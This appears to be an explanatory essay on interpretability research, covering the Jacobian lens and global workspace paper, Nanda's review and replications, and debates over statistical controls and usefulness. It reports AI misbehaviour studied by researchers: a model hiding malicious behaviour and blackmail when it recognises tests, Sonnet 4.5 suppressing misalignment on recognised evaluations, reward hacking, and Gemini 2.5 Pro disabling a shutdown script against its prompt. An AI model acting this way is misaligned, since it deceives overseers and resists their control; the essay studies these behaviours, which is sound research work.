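*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a collection of responses that Anthropic invited, describes one of the clearest examples. While Claude read a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French". When asked which language the passage was in, Claude said French. It also gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello and the franc as the currency before the euro. But when it only had to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish.

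The swap broadly affected Claude's answers to questions about the language but had no effect on ordinary continuation. This is good evidence that the swap was specific, because Claude should have continued in French if the swap had changed everything in the model that relates to Spanish.

The researchers also removed the most active word directions. The model kept most of its basic abilities but did worse on tasks that needed flexible reasoning. This result would be weak evidence by itself, because almost any damage to a model is likely to hurt its performance on difficult tasks more than on easy ones.

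A later experiment deals better with that objection. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the workspace theory, suggested the experiment in their commentary. Claude read a passage that mentioned croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower but didn't name France. It then had to name either that country or a different one. When the researchers removed the "France" direction from later layers, Claude became less likely to say "France" under both instructions. When they removed it from earlier layers, Claude could still name France when asked to, but it said "France" about five times as often when told to name a different country.

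When the model was supposed to avoid saying "France", removing the "France" direction made it say the word more often. This result makes more sense if the model has to keep track of the word to avoid it than if the direction only pushes the model to say it.

### Nanda's review

Anthropic also asked Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, to review the work. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda (2026) separates the claim that models store intermediate results from the claim that this store resembles a global workspace. He accepts the first claim and gives no strong opinion on the second.

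Multi-step arithmetic already gave a reason to expect such a store. To work out (3 + 4) × 2 without writing anything down, a model has to compute 7 in one layer and use it in a later one. The 7 appears in neither the question nor the answer, so it must be somewhere in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues found such intermediate results in successive groups of layers, in the order of the calculation. Directions computed from differences of averages worked at the same layers, which makes it less likely that the result is an artefact of the lens.

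Nanda looked for other explanations of the swaps. For the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", swapping "France" for another country changes the answer, which suggests that the model first identifies France and then looks up its capital. But perhaps the direction for "Paris" is roughly the direction for "France" plus one for "capital city". In that case, swapping "France" would partly swap "Paris" as well, and the answer could change even if the model never identified France first.

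If the model identifies the country first, then swapping the country in the middle layers should work better than swapping the answer there. If both words instead share a general direction for Frenchness, the two swaps should work about equally well. In Claude, swapping the country was significantly more effective, so Nanda considers the shared-direction explanation unlikely.

Nanda is less convinced by experiments on test awareness. Gurnee and colleagues report that removing words such as "fake" and "fictional" can bring out malicious behaviour that the model otherwise conceals. The edit might simply stop the model from writing those words, and not writing that a scenario is fake may itself change how the model behaves. Nanda still expects some real effect, because the unedited model never blackmailed anyone even when it didn't mention a test.

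Another of the paper's experiments has a similar problem. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it, and its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted, as the workspace account predicts. Nanda points out that various other theories could have motivated the same training, so its success is only weak evidence for the workspace account over the others.

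Nanda expects the lens to be useful for suggesting hypotheses in audits, but also to miss important things and produce many false positives. In one successful case, involving fabricated search results, the lens showed words such as "injection" and "fake" because Claude apparently suspected an attempt to manipulate it. Nanda wouldn't have thought of that explanation on first reading. The lens also showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit flaws in its scoring system, but Nanda warns that the narrow training may have made these clues unusually easy to find. If the lens indicated unspoken test awareness in an audit, Nanda would become only moderately more confident that it was present.

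### Attempts on Qwen and GPT-2

Nanda and two junior researchers built a Jacobian lens for the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, using 25 short prompts. They consider the core claims replicated, but the individual results were mixed:

| Experiment on Qwen | Result |
|---|---|
| Concepts shared between languages | Replicated |
| Recognising misspelt words | Replicated |
| Swapping words the model is about to report | Weak but positive effect |
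| Holding a word in mind on request | Moderate success |
| Facts that need two steps, such as the champagne question | Doubtful |
| Planning rhymes | Failed |
| Arithmetic | Failed |

The researchers' first test on the two-step questions looked like a weak success, but swapping the final answer worked better, as the rival explanation predicts. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and that pairs such as France and Paris were too closely related. The failures on rhymes and arithmetic may be due to mistakes in the replication or to Qwen being a weaker model. These explanations are reasonable, but they need to be tested on harder questions and stronger open models, because rhymes and arithmetic were among the Claude results that had most impressed Nanda.

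The team also found that on ambiguous sentences, Qwen's lens often showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean". When the researchers steered against these tokens, Qwen was less likely to recognise puns. For example, when steered, it answered the pun "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" with nutritional advice. But the researchers had chosen the prompts by hand, and removing the tokens instead of steering against them had little effect. Nanda calls this new finding preliminary and hasn't ruled out that the steering just disrupted the model.

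An attempt on GPT-2 failed more clearly. The Jacobian lens was worse than the logit lens at identifying the model's next word in all 11 layers tested on the small version and in 22 of 23 on the medium version. Fitting the Jacobian lens on 150 texts instead of 30 made no real difference.

On GPT-2, the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at predicting both the next word and later words. The next-word test is unfair because the logit lens is designed for that task, but the Jacobian lens also takes later words into account, so it should have had the advantage on those. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and earlier researchers had found that the logit lens works fairly well on it. The failure is therefore weak evidence about Claude, but anyone who builds a Jacobian lens for another model should first compare it with the logit lens.

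### Is it a global workspace?

The J-space could store intermediate results without being a global workspace. The workspace theory also predicts that information enters all at once or not at all, that different contents compete for limited room, and that many parts of the system can use whatever gets in.

Dehaene and Naccache call the work a landmark and see many similarities, though they developed the theory and so have an interest in its success. One similarity is that people can report what is in their workspace, and the model can put the contents of the J-space into words. This is weak evidence, because Gurnee and colleagues built the lens to find contents the model can put into words. They discovered that the same directions also matter for reasoning.

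The other similarities are less certain. The J-space seemed to hold about 25 concepts at once, whereas estimates for human working memory are usually three or four. Further analysis suggested that many of the words group together into about six coherent ideas. Holding a concept in mind made Claude somewhat worse at arithmetic, which suggests that the J-space has limited capacity. With ambiguous input, later layers quickly settled on a single interpretation, as the theory predicts. Dehaene and Naccache proposed a stricter test: showing a model images of gradually increasing contrast to see whether the J-space responds suddenly while earlier layers respond gradually.

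They also note that loops of activity sustain the contents of the workspace in the brain, while a language model passes information through its layers in one direction. The model can return to an earlier result only by processing further tokens.

Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI could be conscious, wrote another of the invited commentaries. They consider the results the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models that this kind of research has produced. But they are uncertain about parts of the case for a workspace, and very uncertain whether language models have experiences.

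Nanda uses the term "working memory", which fits most of the swap experiments as well as "global workspace" does and implies less. The case for the stronger term depends on the evidence for competition and all-or-nothing entry, which is so far weaker than the other evidence.

| Test of the Jacobian lens and workspace | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Specific effects of swaps | Answers about the language changed, but Claude kept writing in Spanish | Passed |
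| Agreement with another method | Differences of averages worked at the same layers | Passed |
| "France" as a step towards "Paris" | Supported in Claude, doubtful in Qwen | Partly passed |
| Replication on other models | Mixed on Qwen, failed on GPT-2 | Partly passed |
| Effect of removing signs of test awareness | Behaviour changed, possibly because the model couldn't write certain words | Partly passed |
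| Limited room and all-or-nothing entry | Early results fit the theory | Partly passed |
| Images of increasing contrast | Proposed by Dehaene and Naccache | Not run |
| Rate of false positives in audits | Nanda asks for more data | Not established |

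## How interpretability researchers have responded

Interpretability researchers have yet to run some of these tests even on the emotion vectors and the Jacobian lens, and they disagree about whether to demand them from every paper. Some want statistical controls to be routine, some care mainly about whether a method solves a practical problem, and others think it is too early for strict standards. Sceptics also doubt that the research deserves so much money and attention.

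### Controls in every paper

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sets out the reformers' position that researchers who make a claim about a network should compare the result with a null model, report its uncertainty and state the claim's scope. The scope includes whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, and which alternatives remain open. Researchers needn't adopt the paper's formal notation, but if asked, they should be able to say which questions, kinds of explanation and error measure they chose.

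The reformers' best argument is that other fields have also had to deal with false positives. Correcting for multiple tests removed the dead salmon's apparent brain activity, but it didn't solve all the problems of brain imaging. In a 2020 project by Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues, research groups analysed the same dataset to answer the same question and got different results. Psychologists responded to false positives with preregistration, larger samples and routine corrections. Interpretability researchers have been adding similar checks one method at a time, such as control tasks for probes and random baselines for SAEs. The reformers think treating these checks as ordinary statistics would make it easier to notice when a paper leaves one out.

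The reformers estimate that these tests need little compute, even for large models, which would answer the most obvious objection to them. Randomising copies of a finished network avoids training new ones. Several nulls need at most one forward pass (a single run of the network on its input). Researchers can reuse saved activations when resampling to estimate uncertainty, and 20 null copies are enough to reach p < 0.05.

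The estimate is about right for the invented team. Running 400 transcripts through 20 random networks takes 8,000 runs, and each run supplies the activations for all 180 candidate signatures. The estimate is too optimistic for SAEs, where the same test would take about ten days. The nulls that need the least compute also aren't always the relevant ones. Rotating saved activations, for example, takes almost no compute but doesn't test a retrained linear probe. If a journal required "a null" without specifying which, many of the papers it received would probably use rotations.

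### Usefulness as the test

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team now judges its work by proxy tasks, which researchers can measure on today's models and which track progress towards a goal they care about, such as catching a model that is hiding its aims.

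The change came partly from disappointment with SAEs. The team spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress by how well a few active features could reconstruct an activation. The scores improved, but it was unclear how much a smaller error mattered. Proxy tasks were more informative. The team had predicted that a classifier built on a few SAE features would perform better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary one, but this was mostly false. Nanda and colleagues still consider SAEs a powerful way to discover things nobody was looking for. They recommend that researchers who already know what they want to study build a dataset for it.

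Their main example of success is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing alignment tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because it had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted an "evaluation awareness" direction from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple steering.

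In a second example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and learned that it would be shut down before it could finish them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's chain of thought, without examining its activations, and found signs that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, Gemini always complied. Without this evidence, the behaviour might have been labelled "self-preservation". Nanda and colleagues recommend trying simple methods like these before sophisticated ones.

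Stephen Casper had made a related demand in 2023, which Lan and colleagues describe as a call for engineering rigour. Suppose a researcher labels a neuron in an image classifier "dog" because of a picture that strongly activates it, and photographs of dogs seem to support the label. By Casper's standard, the label means little until the researcher does something useful with it, such as predicting which mistakes the network will make without the neuron and confirming the prediction.

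Casper and colleagues built a benchmark in which they knew the right answers because they had planted them. They put 12 trojans, which are hidden triggers that cause a wrong answer, into an image classifier. People then tried to identify each trigger in a multiple-choice test, using pictures generated by nine interpretability methods. Even with the better methods, participants picked the right trigger less than half the time on average.

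The reformers reply that a test of usefulness can still produce a false positive if it lacks a null comparison. For example, the sentiment probe on a randomly initialized BERT can help sort film reviews even though the network has learned nothing. Similarly, the rise from 0% to 8% in Sonnet 4.5 supports the label "evaluation awareness" only if subtracting other directions of similar strength has less effect.

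Nanda and colleagues also acknowledge the danger that a measure will stop being a good one once people optimise for it (Goodhart's law). They give the example of a lie detector that scores perfectly on a benchmark by catching only models that write something like "I should lie now". They recommend that researchers regularly look for ways their proxy could fail to track the real goal, but this depends on somebody thinking of the relevant failure.

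*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post in response, argues that researchers who pursue both understanding and better scores end up neglecting understanding. Nanda and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. Their proxy tasks include predictions derived from an explanation, and games in which auditors search for a goal that other researchers trained into a model. Karvonen and colleagues' experiment with edited prompts is one such task.

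The reformers and the pragmatists mainly disagree about labels that work for the wrong reason. Suppose the invented team's signature catches most lies in a customer's chatbot, but only because the customer's system prompt orders the chatbot to tell them. A pragmatist could reasonably keep using the signature there, while a reformer would insist on renaming it before anyone installed it in the furniture shop.

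### A field without a scoreboard

Researchers who try to make models more capable can tolerate some careless statistics, because public benchmarks soon show when an idea doesn't work. Interpretability has no comparable benchmark for whether an explanation is right, so a wrong label can go unnoticed until someone designs an experiment to test it. In the meantime, other people may build on it.

In 2017, the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording studied a 6502 microprocessor, the kind of chip that ran early video games, as if it were a brain. Engineers know exactly how this chip works. Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods, including lesions, tuning curves (which show what makes a unit respond) and dimensionality reduction. The results were plausible but did not explain how the processor works. For example, they disabled transistors one at a time and found some that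 stopped only a single game, such as Donkey Kong, from starting. Under the usual interpretation, these would be "Donkey Kong transistors", even though a transistor performs a simple operation unrelated to any particular game.

The transistor passed a test of necessity and, because the other games still ran, a test of specificity, but its label was still wrong. Three games are too few to show what a transistor does, and a handful of tasks may likewise be too few to show what a direction in a language model does.

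One remedy is to build networks whose workings are known in advance and check whether interpretability methods recover them. Lan and colleagues describe InterpBench, a set of 86 partly artificial transformers (the type of network behind language models) with known circuits. One of its creators has suggested that with this approach, the only remaining problem is making the test networks realistic enough.

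However, researchers can't be sure which algorithm a normally trained network has learned, and a network forced to learn a particular algorithm may not resemble a normal one. Model organisms of deception have the same weakness. A good score on InterpBench therefore can't replace controls the way a good score on a coding benchmark nearly can.

A poor score is easier to interpret than a good one, because if a method can't find a circuit that researchers built into a small network, there is little reason to trust it on a large one. Lan and colleagues want researchers to make passing this test a minimum requirement wherever a known mechanism is available. They also recommend MIB, a benchmark with shared tasks and leaderboards. It keeps some test data private so that nobody can tune a method to the answers.

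### When a lead becomes a claim

Defenders of exploration argue that nobody yet knows what good practice in interpretability looks like, so strict rules could lock in the wrong habits. They also point out that important discoveries are hard to plan. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the practical benefits of their theories before inventing them.

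Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and want part of the field to keep doing it. But they think too many people already do it because it is enjoyable. Their team sets a time limit, aiming for a good sign within two weeks. A researcher who has found nothing to test when the time limit ends may extend it, but should do so only once.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic works more freely, starting with an interesting question or behaviour and trying features, probes and steering until the researchers understand what is going on. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking the final result but not very helpful before then. Nanda and colleagues consider this team unusually successful at exploration, but they doubt that many readers could safely follow its example.

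Lan and colleagues respond to the complaint that standards are premature. They agree that it was good for the field to start without rules, but argue that if it waits much longer, there may be too many incompatible studies to organise. They propose minimal guidelines that are open to revision and that nobody should rely on until they have been tried out. Researchers could at least use early drafts to see where they disagree.

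The reformers don't want to restrict exploration either, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explicitly exempts work that only generates hypotheses. But this exemption is less clear than it looks, because a label can turn from a hypothesis into a claim without anyone running another experiment. Suppose the invented team publishes its "deception signature" explicitly as a lead. A second team uses the direction to choose which transcripts to read. A third reports that only 0.2% of a new model's answers score high on it and concludes that the model is mostly honest. None of the teams has done anything outrageous, but the third is relying on an error rate that nobody has measured.

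A practical rule is to require more tests of a label once people stop checking the results by hand. If they report the score itself, or decide not to look because the score is low, the label needs the tests that the first team was entitled to skip. It would help if the first team listed those tests in its paper, because the third team may never have heard of them.

### Doubts about the whole programme

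Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that researchers who try to explain networks through neurons and circuits are working at the wrong level. They compare this to forecasting the weather by following individual molecules, which meteorologists don't do. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might fit in a kilobyte, about a billion times less. Such a short explanation would have to leave out the unusual cases, where they expect many of the risks to be.

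Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's record. Besides saliency maps and the BERT neurons with several meanings, they describe a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Researchers spent months finding the components involved in one task, but those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. SAEs later did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns "roughly nonexistent" and want to scale the research down.

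The argument about size is convincing against the hope of a complete explanation but weaker against a single label. A thermometer reduces the motion of trillions of molecules to one number, and people can rely on that number because they know how accurate it is. A deception score could be useful in the same way if its error rates were known. The point about unusual cases still applies to a single label, because unprompted lies are rare and the invented team has no examples of them.

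Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend an alternative called representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to a trait and then strengthens or weakens them. Hendrycks and others have used it to make models more honest. The invented team's signature is this kind of pattern. An "honesty" direction can be confounded with obedience or tone as easily as a "deception" direction can, so representation engineering still needs controls.

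Part of the sceptics' case is also out of date. They wrote in May 2025, before Nanda and colleagues presented the Sonnet 4.5 audit as a practical success. They open by reporting that Google DeepMind had deprioritised mechanistic interpretability, but its team describes a narrower decision to do less work on SAEs. By December, however, the same team had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering, so the sceptics were right about how hard that would be.

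In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that networks looked tangled largely because of ordinary, fixable problems. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image classifier, were easy to interpret. With later improvements to the architecture and no change in size or training data, 99–100% of them were. If the same is true of language models, researchers could study neurons directly, without first using a sparse autoencoder to untangle them.

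Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability research, presents this as a working hypothesis. The 99–100% figure is also hard to judge without a baseline. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found patterns even for most random directions in BERT, so a useful baseline would be the share of random directions in the improved image models that also look easy to interpret.

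### Audits and continuous review

It took three papers to work out how small networks combine permutations. Lan and colleagues think much of this work could happen faster if researchers had somewhere to publish results that are too small for a paper. In their example, a researcher tested the published circuit for GPT-2's name-completion task with a stricter method and recovered only a fraction of the original effect. The result appeared in a comment under a blog post, so someone who read only the paper would not have seen it.

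Some interpretability researchers propose a public platform to supplement peer review, where people could post replications, negative results, partial results and criticism at any time. Guidelines would grow out of the discussions, each linked to the evidence for it. The platform would also record which assumptions a claim depends on and warn researchers who follow the claim if one of them fails.

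Lan and colleagues have already compiled tables of common pitfalls and ways to check for them. Many of the entries match tests described in earlier sections, such as random baselines and retraining SAEs with different seeds. These add something:

| Pitfall | Check |
|---|---|
| Showing only favourable examples | Use random or complete samples and report the failures |
| Results of activation patching depend on the choice of altered prompt | Repeat with several kinds of altered prompt |
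| Steering stops working on unfamiliar inputs | Test it on varied benchmarks |
| A human story projected onto the network | Describe what the component does, in operational or causal terms |

The last check would change the wording of many labels. For example, "deception signature" would become something like "direction that separates instructed lies from honest answers". The new label is clumsy, but a reader is unlikely to mistake it for evidence about unprompted lies.

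Lan and colleagues also work through an imaginary audit. A hospital's model reads short patient descriptions and marks possible heart attacks as urgent. Researchers use activation patching to find the responsible components, counting a component as important if patching it raises the probability of the answer "urgent". The auditors easily reproduce the results, but then notice that this probability can rise for the wrong reason.

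Suppose patching a component has these effects:

| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Urgent" | 30% | 36% |
| "Not urgent" | 50% | 60% |
| Anything else | 20% | 4% |

The patch raises the probability of "urgent" from 30% to 36%, but it also raises the probability of "not urgent" from 50% to 60%. The component has only made the model less likely to give an irrelevant answer. A better measure is the logit difference, which here is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. It is −0.51 both before the patch, ln(30/50), and after it, ln(36/60), so the component has no effect on the choice between "urgent" and "not urgent", which is what matters to the patient. In Lan and colleagues' version, several supposedly important components fail in this way, and the auditors reject the study's main claim.

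They also built a simple automatic auditor, in which a language model checks a written explanation of a circuit against ten criteria. A toy explanation of the name-completion circuit met eight of them, failing only the two on random seeds and on ties between equally good circuits. The auditor looks for evidence in the text and doesn't rerun any experiments, so it can catch a missing control but probably not a badly executed one.

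The platform is still a proposal with no community of users. Lan and colleagues admit that checking other people's work brings little prestige, and they hope public profiles and credit for small contributions would help.

### Replications and public reviews

Some groups have started checking published work. Second Look Research, which replicates AI safety papers, ran a summer fellowship and found that many of its most interesting results came from repeating old experiments on newer models. It estimates that rerunning the experiments from a paper it has already replicated costs at most $5,000, and often much less. Most of its examples concern what models write or how they behave. Labels on internals are harder for outsiders to check because companies rarely give them access to the activations of their best models.

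Outsiders therefore have to use open models, so a failure may reflect the model rather than the label. *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* describes an attempt to rebuild the emotion vectors in Llama 3.1 8B without the original code. It reports meeting nine of eleven criteria. The matching vectors passed on 9 of the 12 prompts that suggest an emotion without naming it, a much better result than Hollowell's on Gemma. But one steering test had the opposite of the expected effect. The count understates the importance of that failure, because the claims about blackmail and cheating depend on steering.

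In another change, Anthropic published outside commentaries on its global workspace paper. Peer reviewers' objections often stay private, but anyone can read about the failed replications on Qwen and Nanda's doubts about the experiments on test awareness. Anthropic chose the commentators, so the commentaries aren't a fully independent audit, but they gave readers a list of the paper's weak points almost immediately.

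### How often papers run the controls

It is harder to tell whether ordinary papers have become more careful. Lan and colleagues' tables list pitfalls without estimating how common they are. Casper found four papers with "interpretability" in the title among those accepted at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference, and judged that none tested its method on anything of practical value. That sample is tiny, and Casper assessed the papers' usefulness, not how they handled nulls or confounds.

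In the steering studies discussed earlier, Quirke, Sadeghi and Becker, and Drake and Eberstadt all used random interventions as controls. The better-known papers on the "toxic persona" feature and the emotion vectors report no controls with random directions of equal norm in their main texts. These studies were chosen because they are prominent or instructive, so they can't show what is typical.

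A proper survey wouldn't be difficult. Two people could take a random sample of 100 interpretability papers from one year, record which controls each paper's claims needed and which it ran, and compare their answers. Repeating this a few years later would show whether the calls for reform had made any difference. An automatic auditor like Lan and colleagues' could do the first pass once someone had measured its error rate.
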